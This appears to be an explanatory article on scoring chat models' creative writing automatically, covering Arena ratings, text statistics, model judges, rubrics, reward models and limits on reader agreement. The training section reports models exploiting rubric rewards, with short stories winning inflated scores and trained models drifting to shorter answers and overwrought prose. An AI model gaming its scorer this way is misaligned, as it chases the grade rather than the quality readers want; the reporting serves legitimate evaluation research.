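# Automatic evaluation of open-ended writing and brainstorming by chat models

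## What does it mean to score open-ended writing automatically?

Automatic evaluation of open-ended writing is the attempt to score the stories, emails, speeches and lists of ideas that chat models produce, without a person reading every one. Human graders are slow and expensive, and developers want to compare many models on many texts. Even very small requests are hard to score this way.

Surge AI, whose platform has expert writers judge model output, explains why writing is hard to grade with the example of a user who asks for an eight-line poem about the moon. A simple test would check whether the answer is a poem, whether it has eight lines and whether it is about the moon. A program can count the lines exactly, once somebody has decided whether a blank line between stanzas counts, but it can only approximate the other two checks. It can search for the word "moon", for example, but a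 good poem about the moon may never use the word, and a poem about a dog may use it twice. Even if all three checks worked perfectly, a clumsy poem and one that readers remember for years would both get full marks, because the checks don't measure originality, rhythm, imagery or surprise.

Writing the poem is an *open-ended task*, meaning one with many acceptable answers. An arithmetic problem, by contrast, has an answer key, and a programming exercise has unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and compare its output with the correct output. In both cases somebody defined success in advance, so a computer can grade any number of new answers.

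Shen and Guestrin (2025) point out in *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks* that this kind of grading rests on assumptions that fail for the poem. It assumes a reference answer, but scoring a poem by its closeness to a reference poem would reward copying. It assumes that a grader can judge each answer alone, but novelty depends on what else has been written. The fortieth poem to call the moon a silver coin is less original than the first, even if the wording is identical. It also assumes that competent graders will agree, but readers of poetry often don't.

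Open-ended writing and brainstorming make up a large part of what people do with chat models. Shen and Guestrin collected four earlier analyses of user requests, in which these tasks made up 28% to 62% of the total. The range is only a rough guide because the data are a few years old and the categories are loose. The 28% figure, from Anthropic's study of its own users, includes business strategy and academic writing. Much of this work is not literary, such as cover letters, product names, slogans, condolence messages and advice on awkward conversations.

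### Four ways to get a score

Evaluators of open-ended work have four main tools: human votes, text statistics, model judges, and programs that check constraints.

The best-known collection of human votes is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Surge AI runs a slower version, Hemingway-bench, for which screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals made more than 5,000 blind comparisons and also graded qualities such as coherence and humour. Human votes matter to automatic scoring because researchers usually test automatic scores against human preferences, and because software turns the votes into rankings.

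Text statistics need no reader. The text goes in, sometimes along with a language model or a body of existing writing, and a number comes out. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, selected seven that researchers commonly apply to stories. One is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds each successive token (a word or piece of a word). For a text of N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

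perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Another statistic, the Creativity Index, estimates how derivative a text is. Of the other five, one measures variety of vocabulary, one distance in meaning between sentences, and three repetition of grammatical patterns. Older statistics such as BLEU, built for machine translation, count the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference, so they can't be used without one. All of these statistics take little compute, but none has a fixed relation to quality; a page of random words, for example, also has high perplexity.

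A *model judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare the outputs of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general set-up. The judge receives one or more texts, along with criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Several judges can also be combined as a jury. For the moon poem, the evaluator could paste in the request and the eight lines and ask for a grade from 1 to 10 for imagery. The judge will always return a grade, but it is much harder to establish how often that grade matches a reader's opinion.

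The last tool, which appeared in the opening example, is the *checkable constraint*, a requirement that a program can verify without judgement, such as a word count or a required word. The program takes the text and the requirement and returns a pass or a fail. The result is exact, but it covers only what somebody thought to specify.

### Grading one text, or choosing between two

Judges and people can both work in two formats. One is the *rubric score*, a grade given to one text on its own against listed criteria. *Writer-R1* (2026), a method for training models to write, breaks a rubric into entries, each with a named dimension, a description of what it covers, and score intervals with a description of the performance that earns each one. An entry for the moon poem might be "imagery", covering comparisons and sensory detail but not rhyme, with the top interval for images that are fresh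 and clear.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, give a full example for short stories. Their rubric has six positive dimensions, among them character depth and narrative arc, worth up to 100 points together. Ten negative dimensions, such as generic language, predictability and dialogue problems, can take away up to 151. The judge may also add a bonus or a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything that the list misses. The raw score is

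positives − negatives + bonus − penalty,

and dividing by 108, the highest possible total, puts it on a common scale. A story with 70 points of merit, 25 of faults, a bonus of 3 and a penalty of 2 gets 46, or about 0.43. The arithmetic is transparent, but every number that enters it is a model's opinion.

A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It gives less information than a rubric score because it doesn't show how much better the answer is or why, but the rater doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across texts. With twenty models and one prompt, comparing every pair takes 190 judgements, while rubric scoring takes twenty.

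### From preferences to ratings

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and a pile of preferences does not supply it directly. A *rating* is that number, fitted to many pairwise comparisons so that rating gaps predict win rates. The formula comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the probability that A wins is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, because only the gap matters.

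The formula can also estimate ratings from votes. If A wins 64 of its 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting rating gap is 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most probable, so even two models that were never paired can be compared through opponents they share.

Chess federations use the Elo system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight, which suits people because they improve. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, argues that most models stay the same between votes. The site therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula but fits all the votes at once and ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

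On the creative-writing leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, based on about 1.5 million votes on 425 models, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,521. Under the formula, the leader's expected win rate is 50.6% against Gemini 4 Argon and 56% against the model in fifteenth place, which scored 1,482. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model far down the list at 1,266, should still beat the leader almost one time in five.

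Ratings are also uncertain, which a ranked list can hide. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, prints a 95% confidence interval beside each rating. In its sample output, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,098 points (interval 1,082 to 1,114) and Grok 4 has 1,093 (interval 1,078 to 1,108), so the votes are not enough to tell which is better.

Votes also reflect factors other than the quality of the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two distortions in votes from a new format, in which the site turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit, so that these advantages no longer raise a model's score. This kind of correction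 requires someone to notice the bias and describe it as a variable.

### Agreement, validity and reliability

To test a judge, researchers usually compare its choices with people's. *Agreement* is the share of pairs on which two raters, human or model, prefer the same text. Chance agreement is 50%, because a rater who chose by coin flip would match anyone else's choices about half the time. A rater who reliably scored 30% would still be informative, since reversing each choice would give 70%.

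Guessing which of two stories readers preferred is right about half the time, which makes agreement figures look better than they are. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the best general-purpose judge agreed with human preferences between stories 73% of the time. A rater could get the same figure by knowing the readers' choice on 46% of the pairs and guessing on the rest.

Two further terms from measurement theory are *validity* and *reliability*. A score is valid if it tracks what it should, in this case quality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. A score is reliable if it comes out the same when the scoring is repeated. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error, which makes scores vary unpredictably, hurts reliability, while systematic error,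 which pushes scores the same way each time, hurts validity. More data help only with random error. A million votes will average out moods and misreadings, but if most voters overrate confident prose, the average will overrate it too.

The line counter for the moon poem is perfectly reliable but almost worthless as a measure of poetic quality. Model judges can have the same defect less obviously. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. (Tiwari uses "reliability" more broadly, to mean trustworthiness in general.) LLaMA gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine people also graded the answers. The correlation between a model's grades and the average human grade, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one,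 was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

LLaMA's grades were also about 23 points too high on average. Adding the same amount to every grade would not change the order of the answers, so the low correlation is the more serious fault. The judges were small, the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak writer, and only a fifth of the questions were writing tasks, so the size of the mismatch is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. The mismatch does show that repeating the test cannot replace asking readers.

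Asking readers is also complicated. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested model judges on the same collection of human-graded news summaries. For "fluency", one study gave its judge the definition the human graders used, one wrote its own, and one gave none. The studies used different scales too. A correlation between such scores may be high or low for reasons that have little to do with fluency.

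### Who uses the scores

Scores appear on public leaderboards, but developers also rely on them before releasing a model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, AI companies test many variations of a new model to find the best one, and some of these appear on the site under codenames. LMArena says that its users' votes have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. Choosing the top scorer from a batch has a known hazard, because even if ten variants are equally good, one will score highest by luck, and its score will overstate its quality.

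The most demanding use is in training, where the score becomes the reward. Rajendhran and colleagues did this with their story rubric. For each prompt, a nine-billion-parameter model wrote five stories and a stronger model judged them. Training then made stories that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The model learns nothing if all the stories get the same score, and the researchers expected scores to converge as training went on, so they added a human-written story to each group as a sixth member. It usually scored higher, which kept a gap for the model to learn from.

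They also found that very short stories got inflated scores, because they contained fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults. To correct this, they halved the reward for a story at a quarter of the requested length. They added separate penalties for repetition and empty output. Readers who did not know which model had written which story preferred the trained model's stories to the original's, so a model judge's scores can be good enough to train on.

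Training on an automatic score can also teach bad habits. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, used rubric scores as a training reward on prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell back, while answers to the validation prompts became a third shorter. The score alone doesn't show whether readers would welcome the shorter answers. The side effect was easier to see with the stories. Models trained towards the rubric's positive dimensions began to write purple prose, and Rajendhran and colleagues had to add "overwrought language" to the list of faults.

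## Whose judgement should an automatic score match?

The *reference reader* for an automatic score is the group of people whose judgement the score ought to reproduce, such as professional writers or ordinary users. Surge AI asks working writers for their judgement, while Fein and colleagues counted the upvotes of Reddit users. The choice of group matters because readers differ in training, taste and how long they spend on a text, and they have reached opposite verdicts on fiction by AI models.

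### One set of stories, two verdicts

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas gave 60 language models and 60 people a task that psychologists use to measure creativity. Each writer had to write a story of at most five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. Everyone did this for four sets of words. The researchers discarded stories that ignored the instructions or were far too short or too long, which left 431.

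Three kinds of rater then scored the stories for creativity on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, who rated all 431 stories. The non-experts were 96 members of the public, who rated a subset of 273, with five ratings per story. Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) also rated all 431. All the raters also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story.

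| Raters | Human stories, mean creativity | Models' stories, mean creativity | Correct guesses of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The non-experts mostly knew which stories came from machines but preferred them anyway. Their ratings rose with the number of different words in a story, and the models wrote longer stories. The experts' ratings depended mainly on how much a story differed in meaning from the others written from the same three words. The models did badly on this because their stories resembled each other. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones.

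Some of this gap may come from exposure rather than expertise. Each of the 273 stories got five ratings from a pool of 96 people, so each person rated about 14 stories. The experts read 431, and a phrase that seems atmospheric at first becomes tiresome with repetition. They also recognised AI writing easily, so their low marks may partly reflect a dislike of it in general. Two psychology students are weak evidence about literary judgement, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be a different size for current models. Studies with professional writers have still found a gap in the same direction.

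### What professional readers see

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, named after an older psychological test of creative thinking, was an early attempt to specify how professionals judge writing. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they would measure creativity in a short story, then reduced the 126 suggestions to the test's 14 yes-or-no questions. The questions include whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story avoids clichés, and whether it has a subtext as well as a surface meaning.

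Ten other experts, among them professors of creative writing and literary agents, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. On average, the magazine stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. Those models are long obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but the study's measurements of how well experts agree with each other are still relevant.

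Three experts judged each story. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa (κ), which rescales raw agreement so that chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts' agreement (κ) averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests, about what raters would get by agreeing on 70% of cases when chance agreement is 50%. They agreed well about subtext (0.66) and, oddly, much less about whether a story held together (0.27). Their counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69. Part of that correlation must come from the choice of stories, since almost anyone could have ranked those from *The New Yorker* above those by a 2023 chatbot. An expert took two to two and a half hours to read and judge four stories.

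Two years later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same passages to experts and ordinary readers. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and the ordinary readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Each pair contained a passage of up to 450 words by one of the writers and a model's attempt at the same passage, both in the style of a famous author. When the models worked only from instructions and sample excerpts, ordinary readers leaned towards the AI text on quality, choosing it in 50% to 62% of trials depending on the model. The experts strongly preferred the human writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that preference as 82.7%, but it draws on the same 28 writers and so adds no independent evidence.

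The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and the experts went from preferring the human passages to preferring the AI ones. On writing quality, they now had a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, compared with 70% for general readers. Much of what the experts had penalised before was a recognisable machine style full of clichés, which the extra training removed.

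The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised flow and clarity and often said that a passage was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and the effect of particular images and sentence structures. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar split over very short stories in Spanish, where occasional readers judged by readability and emotional impact. Ordinary readers also differ from one another. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), 21 of 68 lay readers said their creativity scores depended on vocabulary, cohesion and fluency, and another 21 said they depended on how predictable the plot was.

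Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to recover such differences from readers' choices alone. They pooled five existing collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of topics and swings of mood. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer, then grouped the readers by the features their classifiers relied on. This produced two clusters without using any information about readers' backgrounds. Most lay readers were in the cluster that emphasised sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability, while most critics and professional writers were in the one that emphasised themes, rhythm and changes of mood. Literature students were split between the two.

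Marco and colleagues think this explains contradictory findings about AI fiction. In one collection, business students preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time, while in another, experts using the Torrance Test of Creative Writing preferred it 2.2% of the time. But the two groups also read different texts, because the business students compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, and the experts compared chatbots' writing with that of *The New Yorker*. Each reader also judged texts from only one collection, so some of the clustering may be due to the texts. The experiment with the 28 writers and 516 general readers doesn't have this problem, and it also supports the conclusion that training changes what people notice.

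### The case for experts

If readers disagree, one answer is to trust those who know the field. This is the idea behind the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. It defines a creative product as one that people familiar with the domain independently agree is creative. A researcher asks poets to rate poems, or artists to rate collages, using their own idea of creativity, with no list of criteria and no discussion. If their ratings agree, the average is the score. Even Cseh and Jeffries, in their critical review *A scattered CAT*, acknowledge the technique's reputation as a gold standard.

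The technique depends on agreement, and experts agree more than other people. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole found that experts judged students' short fiction far more consistently than non-experts did. In the study with the 28 writers, κ for writing quality before the model's extra training was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. After the training, it was 0.67 and 0.12. With chance at 50%, a κ of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same passage about 54% of the time. Non-experts' opinions are also a poor substitute for expert opinion. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of 90 poems by where they were published, which relies on editors' judgement. The best evaluation by non-experts correlated with this measure at only 0.38.

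Agreement among experts shows that their judgements are reliable, not that they are valid. People who have attended the same workshops may agree because they learned the same taste. The 28 writers were all between 25 and 35 and living in the United States, and 27 had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing. Novices also sometimes rate work much as experts do. Kaufman and colleagues found that the two groups' average ratings differed only slightly, and that their ratings correlated at 0.71.

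Most of what people ask chat models to write isn't literary fiction, and a novelist has no special authority over a condolence message or the name of a bakery. The definition of consensual assessment seems to allow for this, because it asks for familiarity with the domain, not a literary degree. For a wedding speech, suitable observers might be people who have attended a lot of weddings. But then each kind of task needs its own panel, and a single "creative writing" score would have to average across panels with different standards.

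### The case against the average

The writer Gwern Branwen objects to averaging people's preferences at all. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about the models of 2024, he argues that preference learning predicts mass popularity and treats disagreement as noise, rather than learning anybody's preferences. He cites a well-known training paper that measured disagreement between people as high as 35% on simple summaries and took this as a reason to use model judges instead. He says that competing for a higher place on Chatbot Arena pushes developers towards the "lowest common denominator", so a model ends up writing the same agreeable thing for everyone.

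This can happen even when everyone votes carefully. Suppose 100 readers fall into four equal camps. Each camp loves one distinctive style (spare, ornate, comic or experimental), ranks a smooth, inoffensive style second, and dislikes the rest. The inoffensive style then beats each of the others by 75 votes to 25. The rating formula counts every vote equally, however much the reader liked the winner. It therefore gives the inoffensive style a lead of about 191 points and puts it at the top of the leaderboard, although it is nobody's favourite.

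A good reply to this is that when a model knows nothing about the person asking, any of the distinctive styles would disappoint 75 readers out of 100, so the inoffensive one is a sensible default and the vote correctly identifies it. Branwen partly accepts this, granting that greeting-card films and kitsch have their place, but he objects to models that can write nothing else. A vote on one answer can't detect that failure, because the voter doesn't see the model's other answers. He therefore wants tests of many outputs together, such as having a model repeatedly summarise and re-expand a story and counting the rounds until it repeats itself.

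Replacing the crowd with experts would not remove the problem, because consensual assessment also averages the judges' ratings. If critics split into groups with different tastes, an inoffensive story can still get the highest average score.

### What a quick vote captures

Voters on a public arena have one advantage over any expert panel because they wrote the prompt and so know what the request was for. A professional judging somebody else's birthday poem has to guess. With enough votes, the result is good evidence of what people like at first sight, which is perhaps most of what matters for a short email.

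Arena votes are much weaker evidence about anything that takes slow reading to judge. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of stories, each story 400 to 600 words long. They were trained for the task and had six questions to answer about every pair. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the quickest reader to 418 for the slowest. The quickest reader was probably skimming, because reading at least 800 words in 108 seconds takes more than 440 words a minute, even with no time spent on the questions. An arena visitor, with no training and no questionnaire, has less reason to read to the end.

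Popularity also reflects things unrelated to the text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examined what distinguishes preferred items in sixteen tasks, one of them upvotes on stories. Its readers named matters of taste, criteria that could be stated, and how an item had been posted or exposed. Each of the three turned up in about half of the items in one of the two groups compared. Single features of the stories explained little. For example, upvoted stories more often had a lot of dialogue, but always picking the dialogue-heavy story, and flipping a coin when that didn't decide it, would identify the upvoted one only 56% of the time. Statistical corrections can remove known distortions, such as a preference for length or formatting, but they can't make up for voters not having read the text closely.

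### The ceiling on agreement

Whichever readers a developer picks, their disagreements limit how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose every pair of stories has a majority view, and each reader sides with it on 80% of pairs, with independent errors. Two readers then agree on 68% of pairs, because they both side with the majority on 64% (0.8²) and both go against it on 4% (0.2²). A judge that always matched the majority would still agree with a single reader on only 80% of pairs. So a judge that agrees with a single reader on 75% of pairs is closer to the majority than an average reader is, although 75% looks low compared with 100%.

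The limit on agreement is higher when a score is compared with a panel's majority verdict. The majority of three such readers matches the true majority view 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 94.2% of the time. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people contributed to each human verdict.

The example assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that readers are unanimous on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the other 64%. Two readers again agree on 68% of pairs (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but now even a perfect judge agrees with a single reader only 68% of the time, because the evenly split pairs have no majority view. If all we know is that readers agree 68% of the time, the ceiling against a single reader is between 68% and 80%.

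In practice, the highest agreement a judge can reach may be much lower. The seven undergraduates agreed with each other on 53.8% of pairs, which by the same reasoning puts the limit between about 54% and 64%. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure that sets chance at 0, was 0.07. Earlier readers using the same rubric reached about 0.72 on stories that differed far more in quality. As models improve and their stories become closer in quality, human agreement should fall, lowering the limit for a judge.

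Some of the disagreement seems to come from taste rather than error. Each pair contained a story from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and one from an ordinary model. One undergraduate chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%. If readers divide into groups with different tastes, pooling their judgements further lowers the highest agreement an automatic judge can reach. Suppose two equal-sized groups hold opposite views on half of all pairs, and each reader follows their own group 90% of the time. A judge tuned to one group can agree with its members on 90% of pairs. No judge can average more than 70% agreement with both groups combined, because it can match at most 90% of readers on the undisputed pairs and only half of them on the disputed ones.

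## How closely do model judges and text metrics agree with readers?

Common text statistics have almost no relation to how creative a story seems to readers. Model judges do better. When comparing two stories, the stronger untrained judges have matched people's preferences roughly 60% to 75% of the time. But judges often share a bias towards elaborate prose and text by other models, so adding more judges does not cancel out these mistakes.

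### Text statistics

Tutone and colleagues tested their seven text statistics on 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote the other half, 20 stories each, using a different set of prompts. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 on overall creativity and ten related qualities, such as novelty, surprise, fluency and elaboration (richness of detail).

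The researchers calculated perplexity with a small model, Llama-3-8B. The Creativity Index measures how much of a story's wording already exists on the web. For a given phrase length L, a word counts as unoriginal if it belongs to a run of L or more words that also appears in a reference collection, here about 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. The share of words that remain is the story's uniqueness at that length, U_L. The index adds up the shares for lengths 5 to 12:

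Creativity Index = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂.

Suppose a 100-word story contains one six-word phrase that appears on the web, and the rest is new. The phrase counts against the story at lengths 5 and 6, so the story's uniqueness is 0.94 at each of those lengths and 1 at lengths 7 to 12. The index is the sum of these values, 2 × 0.94 + 6 × 1 = 7.88, out of a possible 8. A story copied whole from the web would score 0.

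The researchers compared the statistics with the ratings using Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 (the two scores rank items in opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings, and at no more than 0.11 with their ratings of any other quality. Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21), so readers rated more predictable prose slightly higher on both. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between elaboration and a measure of repetitive grammar. Tutone and colleagues suggest this is because descriptive passages often reuse the same sentence pattern.

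The Creativity Index's poor result is less surprising given that it measures how much a text's wording overlaps with text on the web. A story with a well-known plot would get a nearly perfect score if it shared no five-word phrases with that text.

Some of the weakness comes from the human ratings. Each story got only 2.2 ratings on average, so its mean rating depends partly on who happened to read it. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlated at 0.2, for example, the mean of 2.2 ratings would correlate with the opinion of a large crowd at only about 0.6, and even a perfect statistic could do no better. Correcting for this limit would raise the Creativity Index's 0.07 to about 0.12, which is still negligible.

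### Grades from a model judge

Tutone and colleagues also had the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B grade the same stories for the same eleven qualities. When they asked for all eleven grades at once, the grades tended to rise and fall together, so they started a new session for each grade and gave the model only the story and the definition of one quality. They ran the whole process three times.

The judge's grades clustered at the top of the scale. Every AI story got 5.00 out of 5 on six of the eleven qualities, including creativity and originality, so those grades could not distinguish the five models. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity. Readers' creativity ratings averaged 3.27 for the AI stories and 3.16 for the human ones.

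The judge's grades for the human stories varied enough to compare with readers' ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so, ignoring ties, the judge and readers ordered about 62% of pairs the same way for creativity and 50.5% for surprise. The judge and readers agreed most on elaboration (0.31, or about 66% of pairs), which depends partly on length and visible detail.

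This evidence covers one judge, released in 2024, and one collection of very short stories. Tutone and colleagues say they used a single judge because their computing resources were limited, and that the biases may differ in proprietary models.

### Choosing between texts

Model judges seem to do better when they choose between two stories than when they grade one. In the LitBench test by Fein and colleagues, which counts the story with more Reddit upvotes as the right answer, the best untrained judge agreed with readers on 73% of pairs. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and paired two stories only if their totals differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, because earlier posts have more time to collect upvotes.

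After these steps, the more popular story was still the longer one in 65% of pairs, so a judge could have scored well by measuring length. The researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 2,480 pairs. The corrections affected what a model could learn from the data. A small model trained on pairs selected without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on LitBench. Without the length correction, it levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story.

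Ten untrained judges scored between 58% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), with GPT-4.1 at 70%. For each family of judges, the researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of pairs. Some of the prompts directly asked which story would get more upvotes. The judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so judges from late 2026 may score higher than 73%.

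In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the best of four stories instead of two. Their test, StoryRMB, has 1,133 such sets, and GPT-4o was the best existing judge, with 66.3% correct. Chance is 25% with four stories and 50% with two, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 73%. If the best story has strength w and each of the others has strength 1, as in the formula behind ratings, a judge picks the best of four with probability w/(w + 3) and the better of two with probability w/(w + 1). A score of 66.3% implies a w of about 5.9, which corresponds to about 86% on a choice between two stories.

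The high figure is probably due in part to how the stories were labeled. Four language models first scored the candidate stories. Where their rankings were similar, people only checked the majority's choice. People ranked the stories from scratch only where the models' rankings differed strongly. A judge that tends to rank stories as those four models did therefore has an advantage.

A judge may also do better with a good story to compare against. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, using the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, the 14 yes-or-no questions that experts had answered about magazine stories and chatbots' stories. Asking a model those questions directly had given poor results. Li and colleagues instead showed the judge a chatbot's story next to the *New Yorker* story with the same plot. For each question, the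 judge rated the chatbot's story against the other on a five-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", once with the stories in each order. The chatbot's story passed a question if it was on average no more than slightly worse, and its score was the number of questions it passed.

With Claude 3.5 as the judge, the share of pairs in the same order as the experts' ranking rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Three chatbots each wrote one story for each of 12 plots, which makes only 36 pairs. If that is how the researchers counted, the improvement is four pairs, from 23 to 27. They also chose the pass mark using the same stories.

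The method was also sensitive to details such as the number of steps on the scale. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the correlation with experts was 0.22 with five steps, −0.07 with three and 0.01 with seven. Better evidence comes from another collection of expert-rated stories, on which the researchers kept the same settings. Pairwise accuracy there rose from 0.72 to 0.78. That collection had no stories by professional authors to use as references, so the researchers used stories by GPT-4, which had the highest expert ratings.

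Outside fiction, *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared model judges with marketing professionals. In the study, 678 practitioners chose between the answers in 11,012 pairs, all short responses to briefs for 100 brands. The briefs asked for an insight, a campaign idea or a "wild" idea, and 16 models wrote the answers. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs under three prompts. The researchers turned each set of choices into a ranking of the 16 models and compared it with the practitioners' ranking.

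The 27 correlations, one for each combination of three judges, three prompts and three kinds of brief, ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. With only 16 models to rank, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and only five did. But all 27 were positive, which would be unlikely if the judges' choices were unrelated to the practitioners'.

The human ranking was also uncertain. The top model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. Each model took part in roughly 460 comparisons per kind of brief, which gives its win rate a margin of error of four or five percentage points, and most win rates lay between 45% and 55%. A second panel of practitioners might well have reordered many of the models. Bhat and colleagues conclude that developers should not rank models with such judges. Their data support that for models this close together, but don't show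 how the judges would do with models further apart.

### Judges trained on readers' choices

If general-purpose judges have the wrong taste, researchers can train a judge on examples of the right one. A *reward model* is a model trained to give a text a score that predicts people's preferences. Fein and colleagues trained several on 43,827 pairs of older Reddit stories. The most accurate kind scores each story separately and learns from the difference between the two scores, using the loss

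loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d))),

where d is the score of the preferred story minus the score of the other. If the preferred story leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which pushes preferred stories up the scale. With eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general-purpose models are thought to have, the best reward model agreed with readers on 78% of pairs. Another type of reward model simply named the better story and was almost as accurate. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasons first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

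The follow-up study with people was less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 votes per pair, they chose the story the model ranked higher 56.4% of the time. That is better than chance, but the pairs should have been easy to judge because they came from opposite ends of the model's ranking. Even a perfect judge would not have reached 100%, though, because crowd workers disagree with one another.

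The reward model did even worse on five outside collections, which consist largely of drafts by language models and edited versions of them. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, including the collection from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing study, where it got 68 of 144 pairs right. It had learned what makes one Reddit user's story more popular than another's, and that helped little in choosing between texts by chatbots.

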